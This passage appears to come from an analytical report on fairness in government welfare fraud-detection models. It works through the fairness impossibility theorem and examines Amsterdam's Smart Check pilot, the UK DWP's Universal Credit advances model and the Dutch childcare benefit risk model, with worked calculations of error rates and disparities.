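Rightly flagged people make up p × TPR of the group. For each of them there are FDR / (1 − FDR) wrongly flagged people. If a third of the flags are wrong, for example, there is one wrong flag for every two right ones. Wrongly flagged people are therefore p × TPR × FDR / (1 − FDR) of the group. To get the false positive rate, divide this by 1 − p, the share of the group with nothing to investigate:

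FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

With the Amsterdam figures, this gives:

- Dutch applicants: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26
- Non-Dutch applicants: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44

Suppose the city could build a model that was wrong about a third of the people it flagged in each group and found half of the true cases in each. The last two factors would then be the same for both groups, but the first would still be 0.89 for one and 1.48 for the other, so the false positive rates would be 22% and 37%.

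Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published this equation in a slightly different form to settle a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of White defendants, a score that was equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

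Under the equation, all the measures can be equal if the base rates are equal or if prediction is perfect. With perfect prediction, nobody is wrongly flagged, although the flagged shares will still differ with the base rates.

Amsterdam's base rates are doubtful. They describe how staff labelled certain cases, and shares of 47% and 60% are far too high to represent ordinary applicants, of whom caseworkers flagged only about 7%. If the city had investigated people at random, the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants might have shrunk or disappeared, along with much of the conflict between the measures.

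### What the theorem does not rule out

Under the theorem, the measures cannot all be exactly equal across groups when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. This does not prevent all the gaps from shrinking together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorem when it writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias" by another.

Suppose better information had let Amsterdam halve the number of wrongly flagged people in both groups while still finding the same true cases. The gaps between the groups, in percentage points, would have changed as follows:

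| Measure | Gap in the original model | Gap with half the wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.7 |

Every gap is smaller, although none has closed. A city can also equalise some of the measures exactly if it accepts a gap in another. For example, with the Amsterdam base rates and a false discovery rate of one third in both groups, both would have a false positive rate of about 27% if the model found 60% of the true cases among Dutch applicants but only 36% among non-Dutch applicants. The city would then miss more problems among non-Dutch applicants, which some people would consider unfair and others would hardly mind.

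Exact equality is also a stricter standard than most agencies need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if an agency accepts small differences between groups, many models can nearly equalise the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the share of true cases missed, even when base rates differ moderately. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on conflicting standards for AI, tests on 18 real datasets also suggest that the theory often exaggerates the practical trade-off. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) reduced several gaps at once by adjusting a model's outputs, with little loss of accuracy.

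How an agency closes a gap in error rates also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9%, almost equal to the first group's. But nobody in the first group is better off, and almost three times as many people in the second are wrongly flagged. If a flag leads to an investigation, this is a poor way to equalise the rates.

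A gap can close without any change in how the city treats people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a critique of such measures, points out that a false positive rate falls when more low-risk people join the group. Suppose 403 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants have nothing to investigate, and the model wrongly flags 177 of them. If 200 more people submit flawless applications and the model flags none of them, the false positive rate falls from 44% to 29% and the false positive share from 18% to 15%, although the same 177 people still face a needless investigation.

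### The test on past applications

Before putting Smart Check into use, the city tested it on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

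The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's pattern. The difference is puzzling at first, because the model had learned from the city's past investigations.

One possible explanation is that caseworkers needed less evidence to send a Dutch applicant to the investigators. Suppose they referred 100 Dutch applicants, often on a slight suspicion, and the investigators found problems in 47 cases. They referred 100 non-Dutch applicants only on a stronger suspicion, and the investigators found problems in 60. If the two groups of applicants are the same size, more Dutch people were wrongly investigated, 53 compared with 40. But a model trained on these 200 files will learn that non-Dutch applicants are riskier, so the caseworkers' bias against Dutch applicants can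 become a bias against non-Dutch applicants in the model. Nobody has tested whether this happened in Amsterdam, though it would fit both findings.

Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that bias could enter more directly if the model copied caseworkers' past mistakes about an ethnic group.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for cases with nothing to investigate.

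The usual formula for this technique sets each weight so that the label and the group become unrelated:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 cases. Of 600 people with a Western nationality, 270 (45%) are investigation worthy, and of 400 people with a non-Western one, 260 (65%) are. Overall, 53% of cases have the label. An investigation-worthy Western case gets a weight of 0.60 × 0.53 / 0.27, or 1.18. The other weights are:

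| | Investigation worthy | Nothing to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western nationality | 0.82 | 1.34 |

The weighted base rate is now 53% in both groups. Inferring an applicant's nationality from other variables therefore no longer improves the model's predictions, so the model is less likely to use those variables as stand-ins.

This gave people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost the same false positive share on the past applications. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

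The gap in the false discovery rate grew, however. Reweighting probably pushed some borderline Dutch applicants over the threshold, and these applicants were less likely to have a real problem. Among non-Dutch applicants, only the stronger cases stayed above it. Flags against Dutch applicants were already less reliable, so both changes widened the gap.

Full-time parents also had a higher false positive rate than other applicants under the original model, and reweighting widened the gap. This can happen if, for example, many of the cases that gained weight involved parents, because the model then learns to associate parents' circumstances with risk. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

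Reweighting also leaves the labels unchanged. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a study of methods for correcting biased models, cites an experiment on hiring data in which researchers equalised the base rates. The result looked fair by the usual measures, but they still found a difference of about 10% when they compared it with data from audit studies. Amsterdam judged its corrected model by its own staff's opinion of what deserved an investigation, so it could have missed a similar problem.

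### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check scored every new welfare application, nearly 1,600 of them. A flag could now lead to a real investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The model also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. Accounts differ on how well the city could make this comparison. The joint investigation describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes in its technical analysis that the model replaced the caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare the biases of the two.

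Investigations increased because more than half of the training cases were investigation worthy, so the model scored applicants as if problems were that common. At that rate, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of ordinary applicants had a real problem, the odds for an average applicant would be 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075, compared with about 1 in the training data. The 7% is only a rough guide, because it is the share caseworkers used to flag. The odds for someone with a score of 0.56 would then be 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.10, a probability of 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only people who were more likely than not to have a problem.

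Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. But a low threshold alone doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from the people in the training data in ways that made the reweighting too strong. The reweighting corrected for a difference in base rates among people whom the city had chosen to investigate. If the difference among all applicants was smaller, the correction would have put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage. However, that would not explain why the same correction seemed about right on past applications.

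Chance is another possible explanation, at least for the difference between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the women and 8.2% of the men. The women's share is 22% higher, but the gap is only 1.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 2.8 points. If the shares were 30% and 24.6%, the women's share would still be 22% higher, but the gap would be 5.4 points with a margin of about 4.4, making chance a less likely explanation. A longer pilot would have helped to distinguish bias from chance.

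### Whether to keep trying

Several staff members wanted a longer pilot. De Koning suggested another 12 months of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

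The Participation Council, which represents clients and whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, had wanted the city to stop much earlier. It first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, and its objections persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. But in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

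The arithmetic supports the council's concern. Of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A model that found half of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would flag 15 fraudulent applications and about 48 others. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debt, which are more common than fraud. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said the council had distrusted the model from the start. She and other advocates thought the city should have dealt with the rising cost of living, the duty to report every change of circumstances, and the distrust recipients feel from officials.

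De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. De Koning may be right, but the members were being asked to accept a risk on behalf of people who would gain little if the model worked and could lose their income for weeks if it failed. *The Fairness Handbook* advises staff to include people affected by a model when they choose a definition of fairness, but the council had already withdrawn by the time the city ran its first bias tests in May 2022.

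Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the idea that technical adjustments could make the model fair. He warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The result for parents supports his warning. The city could have tested more groups, but with 1,600 applications, many would have been too small for a clear result. De Zwart also argued that nobody can predict citizens' future behaviour from past data. This objection applies less well to Smart Check, which looked for errors in applications that people had already submitted.

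Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, saw the main failure as political. The council learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it, after years of development. She felt that officials had followed many careful protocols without anyone first deciding, as a matter of policy, what counts as bias or when profiling is justified. For example, the choice of the false positive share determined whose interests the model would protect, but elected councillors had no vote on it.

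When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, considers this an evasion, because many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. One answer is that the pilot gave the city no reason to prefer the model, which was no more accurate than the caseworkers and had much the same biases. But that does not excuse leaving the caseworkers' bias uncorrected. The city promised a report on that bias, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

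## Disparities found and accepted in UK Universal Credit

In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found that one of its models flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. The department concluded there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using the model, whereas Amsterdam gave up its welfare model after a live pilot revealed bias.

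The model checks requests for advances from people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on a low income. New claimants usually wait five weeks for their first payment. Those who can't manage until then can ask for an advance, which is a loan of up to the amount of that payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

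### What happens to a flagged request

The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record published in December 2025. The model's training labels come from the outcomes of past requests. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* adds that the software flags requests that score above a threshold. DWP has not disclosed the threshold, the variables or the amount of training data, because it believes fraudsters could use them.

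A flagged request goes straight to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines the request. The employee isn't shown the score or told that the model selected the request. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, some of which the model rated as low-risk, so staff can't assume that every case is suspicious. People whose requests are declined can ask again, and DWP decides separately whether they are entitled to Universal Credit.

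The control group also shows how well the model works. Staff found fraud 2.9 times as often in flagged requests as in the control group, which combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that the group includes the same percentage of each type, not the same number. If half of the control group were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half that of flagged requests, so the ratio could not exceed two.

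### The analysis released in 2024

DWP analysed the model's fairness in February 2024, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP compared how often the model referred people from different groups to staff, and the outcomes of those referrals. DWP found statistically significant disparities in both for every trait it analysed: age, disability, marital status and nationality.

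The redactions hid the size of the disparities and, in most cases, their direction. Readers could not tell which age groups the model wrongly flagged more often, or whether disabled people fared better or worse than others. DWP had not tested for disparities by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but said it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" about those traits either, because its safeguards applied to everybody.

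DWP had used similar words before. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* notes that the department said in an annual report that the results of a fairness analysis raised no immediate concerns, but didn't publish them. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments, had also noted some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants.

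Outsiders found it hard to learn more. For *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025), Morgan Currie and Alli Spring examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's automated fraud checks. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part. In four cases it released documents only after someone complained to the Information Commissioner.

### The ratios published in 2025

DWP disclosed the size of the disparities in July 2025, in a new assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports two ratios for each group. The first is the share of the group's requests that the model flagged, divided by the same share for a comparison group. The second is the same calculation for the share of flags that were correct, meaning that an employee then refused the advance.

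| Group | Comparison group | Flagged | Flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

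Every ratio except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals is statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation. With enough data, even a small difference can be significant. If the model flagged 2.0% of 100,000 requests from one group and 2.2% of 100,000 from another, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.13 percentage points. The gap of 0.2 points would therefore be significant, although it would affect only two in every thousand requests.

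DWP therefore applied a second test, calling a disparity "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25, the same limits Amsterdam's holiday rental team used. The ratio of 1.13 for people aged 25–34 was significant but not notable. The ratio of 2.80 for people aged 55–65 was both. Flags on people aged 55–65 were also much less likely to be right, so this group faced needless reviews at least 2.8 times as often as people aged 35–44.

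The ratio of 49 should be treated with more caution, because few people over 65 can claim Universal Credit and they made up only 0.1% of the data. But it still limits what share of the other age groups the model can have flagged. Even if the model flagged everyone over 65, it flagged at most 1 / 49.24, or about 2%, of people aged 35–44. By the same reasoning, it flagged at most 5.7% of those aged 55–65.

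### DWP's standard for a good result

DWP considers a disparity a good sign if both ratios differ from parity in the same direction. If the model flags a group more often and is also right more often when it does, DWP takes this as evidence that the model has found a real difference in fraud. It adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a higher ratio doesn't mean that genuine members of the group are more dishonest. That is true, but the model still flags some honest applicants because fraudsters imitate people like them.

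This standard takes account of direction but not size, which makes the result for couples look better than it is. DWP called it good because both ratios are below 1. But the model flagged couples almost as often as single people, and its flags on couples were right only a quarter as often. Suppose it flags 2% of 10,000 requests from single people and 40% of those flags are right. Applying DWP's ratios to 10,000 requests from couples gives:

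- Single people: 200 flagged, 80 rightly and 120 needlessly
- Couples: 166 flagged, 16 rightly and 150 needlessly

DWP found nothing to correct, but couples would have more needless reviews than single people whenever more than about 21% of the flags on single people are right.

DWP judged the result for non-UK nationals inconsistent because the model flagged them more often, but its flags were no more likely to be correct. The result would look fair by the false discovery rate but not by the false positive rate.

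### The traits DWP could not test

Age was the only legally protected trait that DWP says it tested in 2025. Claimants can answer optional questions about ethnicity and other traits, but DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of the people concerned have responded, and too few of the flagged applicants had. Amnesty International argued in evidence to Parliament that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The 70% rule is a reasonable protection against misleading statistics, but a response rate below it doesn't show that there are no disparities. American researchers studying tax audits also lacked data on race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods.

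In 2024 DWP counted disability, marital status and nationality as protected characteristics. In 2025 it replaced the first two with whether a claimant reported an illness and whether the claim was joint, and correctly noted that these don't match the legal definitions. It also wrote that nationality is not a protected characteristic, which is misleading because the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality.

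The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, looked into the concerns about nationality. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that it closed the inquiry in August 2026, after DWP showed it confidential information that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. This addresses direct use of nationality but doesn't explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, which could happen if other variables act as stand-ins for nationality. The IMA nevertheless concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage, which is hard to reconcile with that ratio unless the disparity falls entirely on people from outside the EU.

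### Whether a caseworker can correct the selection

DWP calls human review its "ultimate safeguard". Hiding the score from staff is a sensible precaution against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice. Computer Weekly noted that the 2024 analysis left out this bias. How well the precaution works depends partly on how many control requests staff receive, because if nearly all their cases come from the model, they may guess that a new one does too.

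But caseworkers decide only the cases the model flags, so even if their decisions are fair, the burden of the checks stays just as unequal. Suppose the model flags 100 of 10,000 UK nationals and, at DWP's ratio, 227 of 10,000 non-UK nationals. If about a fifth of the flags in each group are right, staff who never make a mistake will refuse 20 requests from the first group and 44 from the second. They will also clear 80 honest people in the first group and 183 in the second, all of whom will have been through a review.

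The campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating a DWP scoring system on behalf of disabled claimants. Its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers received a mix of high-risk and low-risk cases without scores, and concludes that, to the best of Foxglove's knowledge, the algorithm was not causing unfair investigations of disabled people. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the score didn't influence caseworkers once they had a case.

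Staff decisions also determine what counts as a correct flag. If an employee refuses an honest applicant who can't find the right documents, DWP records that the model caught a fraudster. Such mistakes can then enter the labels used to train later versions. An independent recheck of some refusals would show how often staff wrongly refuse honest applicants.

### One day's delay

DWP makes a fairly good case that the model does little harm. It paid half of the flagged but approved advances within a day of the request, while the median for requests that no fraud control had stopped was the same day. Before these controls existed, every claimant had to attend an in-person appointment to get an advance, so the present system is easier for most people.

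A delay can still harm someone who asks for an advance because they have no money for food or heating. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. With a median of one day, a tenth of approved applicants could still have waited two weeks. The figure also excludes people whom DWP wrongly refused and those who gave up when staff asked for more evidence. The National Audit Office treats such requests as part of the burden on claimants. Its report *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* notes that older claimants and non-UK nationals were more likely to have to find and provide additional evidence.

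How much this matters overall depends on how many people the model flags, a figure DWP withheld from its transparency record. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the model scores almost a million requests a year. Given the 2% limit for people aged 35–44, it probably flags no more than about 3% of all requests, or 30,000. Staff refuse roughly 2,300 requests a year. More than nine in ten flagged people have a needless review if the model flags 30,000 a year, compared with just over half if it flags 5,000.

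### Losses to fraud

DWP also cites the cost of fraud to justify the model. In 2020 the NAO reported that the department had received around 100,000 fraudulent requests for advances in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. DWP estimates fraud and error in advances at between £0 and £60 million for 2024–25, and says the model helped to more than halve the problem.

The model's contribution seems to be small. Peter Schofield's *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, puts its direct savings at under £5 million over three years, or less than £1.7 million a year, from about 7,000 refused requests. The department overpaid £9.5 billion across all benefits in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

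Schofield argued that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly. They may well have deterred some fraud, but his letter doesn't separate the model's share from that of the other controls. He also acknowledged that DWP has no programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances precisely. Sam Trendall reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) that the department would not clarify whether the model had saved more than it cost.

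The model finds fraud better than random selection. That supports targeting checks, but it doesn't show that DWP has to accept these particular disparities to target them. A model with smaller disparities might perform almost as well. In the transparency record, under alternatives considered, DWP wrote only that its other fraud controls complement the model.

### How large a disparity would be too large

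DWP has not said how large a disparity would have to be for it to switch the model off. When it finds a "notable" disparity, it examines it further and may decide that the model is successfully finding fraud within the group. If it decides otherwise, it retrains the model. After the 2025 results for older people and non-UK nationals, DWP promised to retrain the model and kept using it in the meantime.

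DWP has therefore accepted these disparities, at least for now. Foxglove quotes the head of Universal Credit as saying that "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". This is right in the sense that a model that treated every request as equally suspicious would be useless, but it doesn't settle how many extra checks honest people aged 60 should face so that DWP can save a given sum. A department that had fixed a limit in advance could show that it had weighed its safeguards and savings against the disparity. Without a limit, it can use the same reasons to defend a ratio of 1.3, 2.8 or 49.

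DWP planned to assess the retrained model's effectiveness during 2026. The *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, is about that assessment. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee published the letter in September.

### From advances to case reviews

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. In the published answer, *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood gave no figures and said that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to help select existing claims for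 review, with staff making all the decisions.

Both statements can be true because a review is not formally a fraud investigation. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes these reviews as checks on whether people receive the right amount, which may reveal an overpayment, an underpayment or possible fraud. A model can choose a claim for review, and an employee who finds something suspicious can then pass it to investigators, so the model has not referred the claim "directly". The answer does not cover the advances model for a similar reason, because that model sends loan requests to an employee for review.

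The answer is still misleading. DWP describes the advances model as a fraud prevention control, and Greenwood listed case reviews among the department's measures against fraud. At a hearing in December 2025, recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), Schofield said the reviews address claims "that we can identify as fraudulent". The narrow wording let the department avoid giving Parliament a breakdown by group, part of which it had already published for advances.

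Reviews affect far more money than advances do, so DWP has a much stronger financial reason to target them well. It had reviewed more than a million claims by May 2025 and saved £1.35 billion, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025). It has extended the programme to 2031.

A review can also do much more harm than a day's wait for a loan. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whose first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. DWP began another within three months, although it is supposed to wait at least six, and a third in November 2026. Her doctor had warned the department that she was a suicide risk. The independent examiner upheld her complaint that DWP had ignored her requests to speak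 to its welfare team. Nothing indicates that a model selected her for review.

Currie and Spring found that DWP has also piloted models to detect undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing errors and undeclared savings. Internal analyses obtained by Big Brother Watch show disparities in pilot models too.

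## Nationality, family and foreign ties as risk signals in the Netherlands and Denmark

Britain's DWP persuaded a regulator that nationality was not a risk factor in its model for benefit advances, but the Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefit did use nationality. DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, left origin out of its risk profile, but its checks still fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. Denmark's benefits agency looks for ties to foreign countries and for households it considers unusual. In all these systems, whether a person is suspected can depend on how an agency defines a category such as "not Dutch" or "unusual household".

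### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income families and a third for high-income families. It pays in advance and settles the final amount later, so parents can end up owing money.

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority's benefits department used a risk classification model every month to choose which applications for childcare and housing benefit to check. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the childcare checks and published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. According to the report, the model compared each new or changed application with past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen variables, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare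 centre, and produced a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see what had raised a score.

The department said it wanted to catch errors early so that parents would not face large bills later, a sensible aim for a benefit paid in advance. But a 2024 parliamentary inquiry found that the department had confused the risk of an incorrect application with the risk of fraud.

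### Training examples from a fraud register

The first training examples came from people already under suspicion. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, told parliament that the department built the model in 2013 using checked and corrected cases from the forerunner of FSV, its fraud register.

Some of the model's later training examples came from a watchlist. Staff put about half of the people in FSV on this list by hand, and the minister could not explain why they chose some people and not others. Officials reviewed every application from a person on the list, and the department used their conclusions to train the model further. This is a severe form of selective labels, and the problem was smaller in Rotterdam, where the training data included some people whom the city had picked at random.

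The labels also depended on how strictly officials applied the law. Until October 2019, officials could reject a whole application if a parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the costs. The model would then have learned from an "incorrect" example that looked no different from a serious case. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the cases that the model selected, but many of these "errors" may have been trivial under such strict rules, so the rate may overstate how well the model found serious ones.

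### One category for lawful and unlawful residents

One of the model's variables was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The department said it had used this variable since 2013, and surviving records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The model treated people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and put everyone without Dutch nationality in a single category.

Nationality does have some bearing on childcare benefit, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model's category didn't match that rule:

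| Applicant | Can qualify for the benefit | Category in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, with or without another nationality | Yes | Dutch |
| EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality | Yes | Not Dutch |
| EU citizen not registered | No | Not Dutch |
| Non-EU citizen with a valid residence permit | Yes | Not Dutch |
| Non-EU citizen without one | No | Not Dutch |

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggested a variable that would have followed the law more closely by grouping Dutch applicants with registered EU citizens and holders of valid permits. Lawfully resident foreigners would then not have received a higher score for being foreign. Because this less intrusive option existed, the regulator ruled that the department's variable was unnecessary and discriminatory on the ground of nationality. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for improperly processing applicants'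 nationalities, according to Computable.

The department's director argued that being non-Dutch could never produce a high score by itself. The same is true of most variables in a scoring model. It is a weak defence because nationality can still decide which of two applicants an official checks, if they give the same answers and both are close to the threshold.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) goes further than the regulator and calls the use of the variable racial profiling. It argues that nationality is part of ethnicity, and that using the variable reveals an assumption that foreigners are more likely to break the rules. The government replied that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. This reply fails because the model gave people without Dutch citizenship a higher score. The regulator, however, found too little evidence to establish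 that the department had intended to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or that it could have foreseen such an effect.

The evidence of ethnic profiling is stronger in some investigations that did not rely on the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the department examined all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. In its own scan, the department found no link between the nationality and misuse of the benefit, and concluded that a shared location was a more likely connection.

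### Full repayment for small errors

The harshest consequences came from the law and the way officials enforced it. Suppose a low-income family has childcare costs of €15,000. The state pays 96%, or €14,400, and the parents must pay the other €600. If they pay only €500, the department could reclaim the entire €14,400 under the strict interpretation of the law. A high-income family that made the same mistake would owe about €5,000, because it received less help.

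Officials could also label parents as fraudsters, however small the error. Amnesty International reports that if these parents had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authority automatically assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking, and they lost access to a payment plan. Both families in the example would exceed that limit, so the tax authority could treat the size of the debt as evidence of a parent's intentions. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

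Some families lost their homes, and others broke up under the strain. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned the following month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received compensation of €30,000 or more. The state secretary had promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud, but the scheme was slow and complicated, and some parents faced years of waiting.

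It is difficult to say how much of this harm began with the model. The official study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 (roughly 7%) are recognised victims of the scandal. Most of the selections concerned housing benefit, however. If all 5,500 victims came from the roughly 26,000 selections for childcare benefit, the share would be about a fifth. Many other victims came to the department's attention in other ways, such as through investigations of a childcare centre that extended to all the parents who used it.

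For the same study, staff compared 1,200 files the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks, to see whether officials had treated the first group more harshly. They found no sign of harsher treatment. In the childcare cases, 221 parents selected by the model did not fully answer a request for information, and officials sent a reminder to 71 of them (32%). In the comparison group, they sent one to 14 of 197 parents (7%). When officials sent no reminder, the department went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit.

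This is fairly good evidence that the model did not make officials stricter. But the comparison group for childcare was people with large benefits, whom the department also considered high-risk, and the group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The study also did not examine whether the model had selected the right people. Its findings fit the minister's 2021 explanation that a high score made a large correction more likely because it exposed people to an overly strict application of the law. Under milder rules, the same biased selection would have ruined far fewer families, though it would still have led to many needless checks.

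In 2021 the minister told parliament that the investigations into organised fraud had not used the model. The following April, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) corrected this, writing that the team that helped decide whether to open such investigations had received the model's risk scores and could pass them on to investigators.

### What remained after the department dropped nationality

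The department removed the nationality variable from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions. An official analysis from April 2022, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, makes it possible to see who ranked highest afterwards. It includes the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019:

| | 1,000 highest scores | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
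| Without Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| At least three children in childcare | 12.0% | 6.2% |

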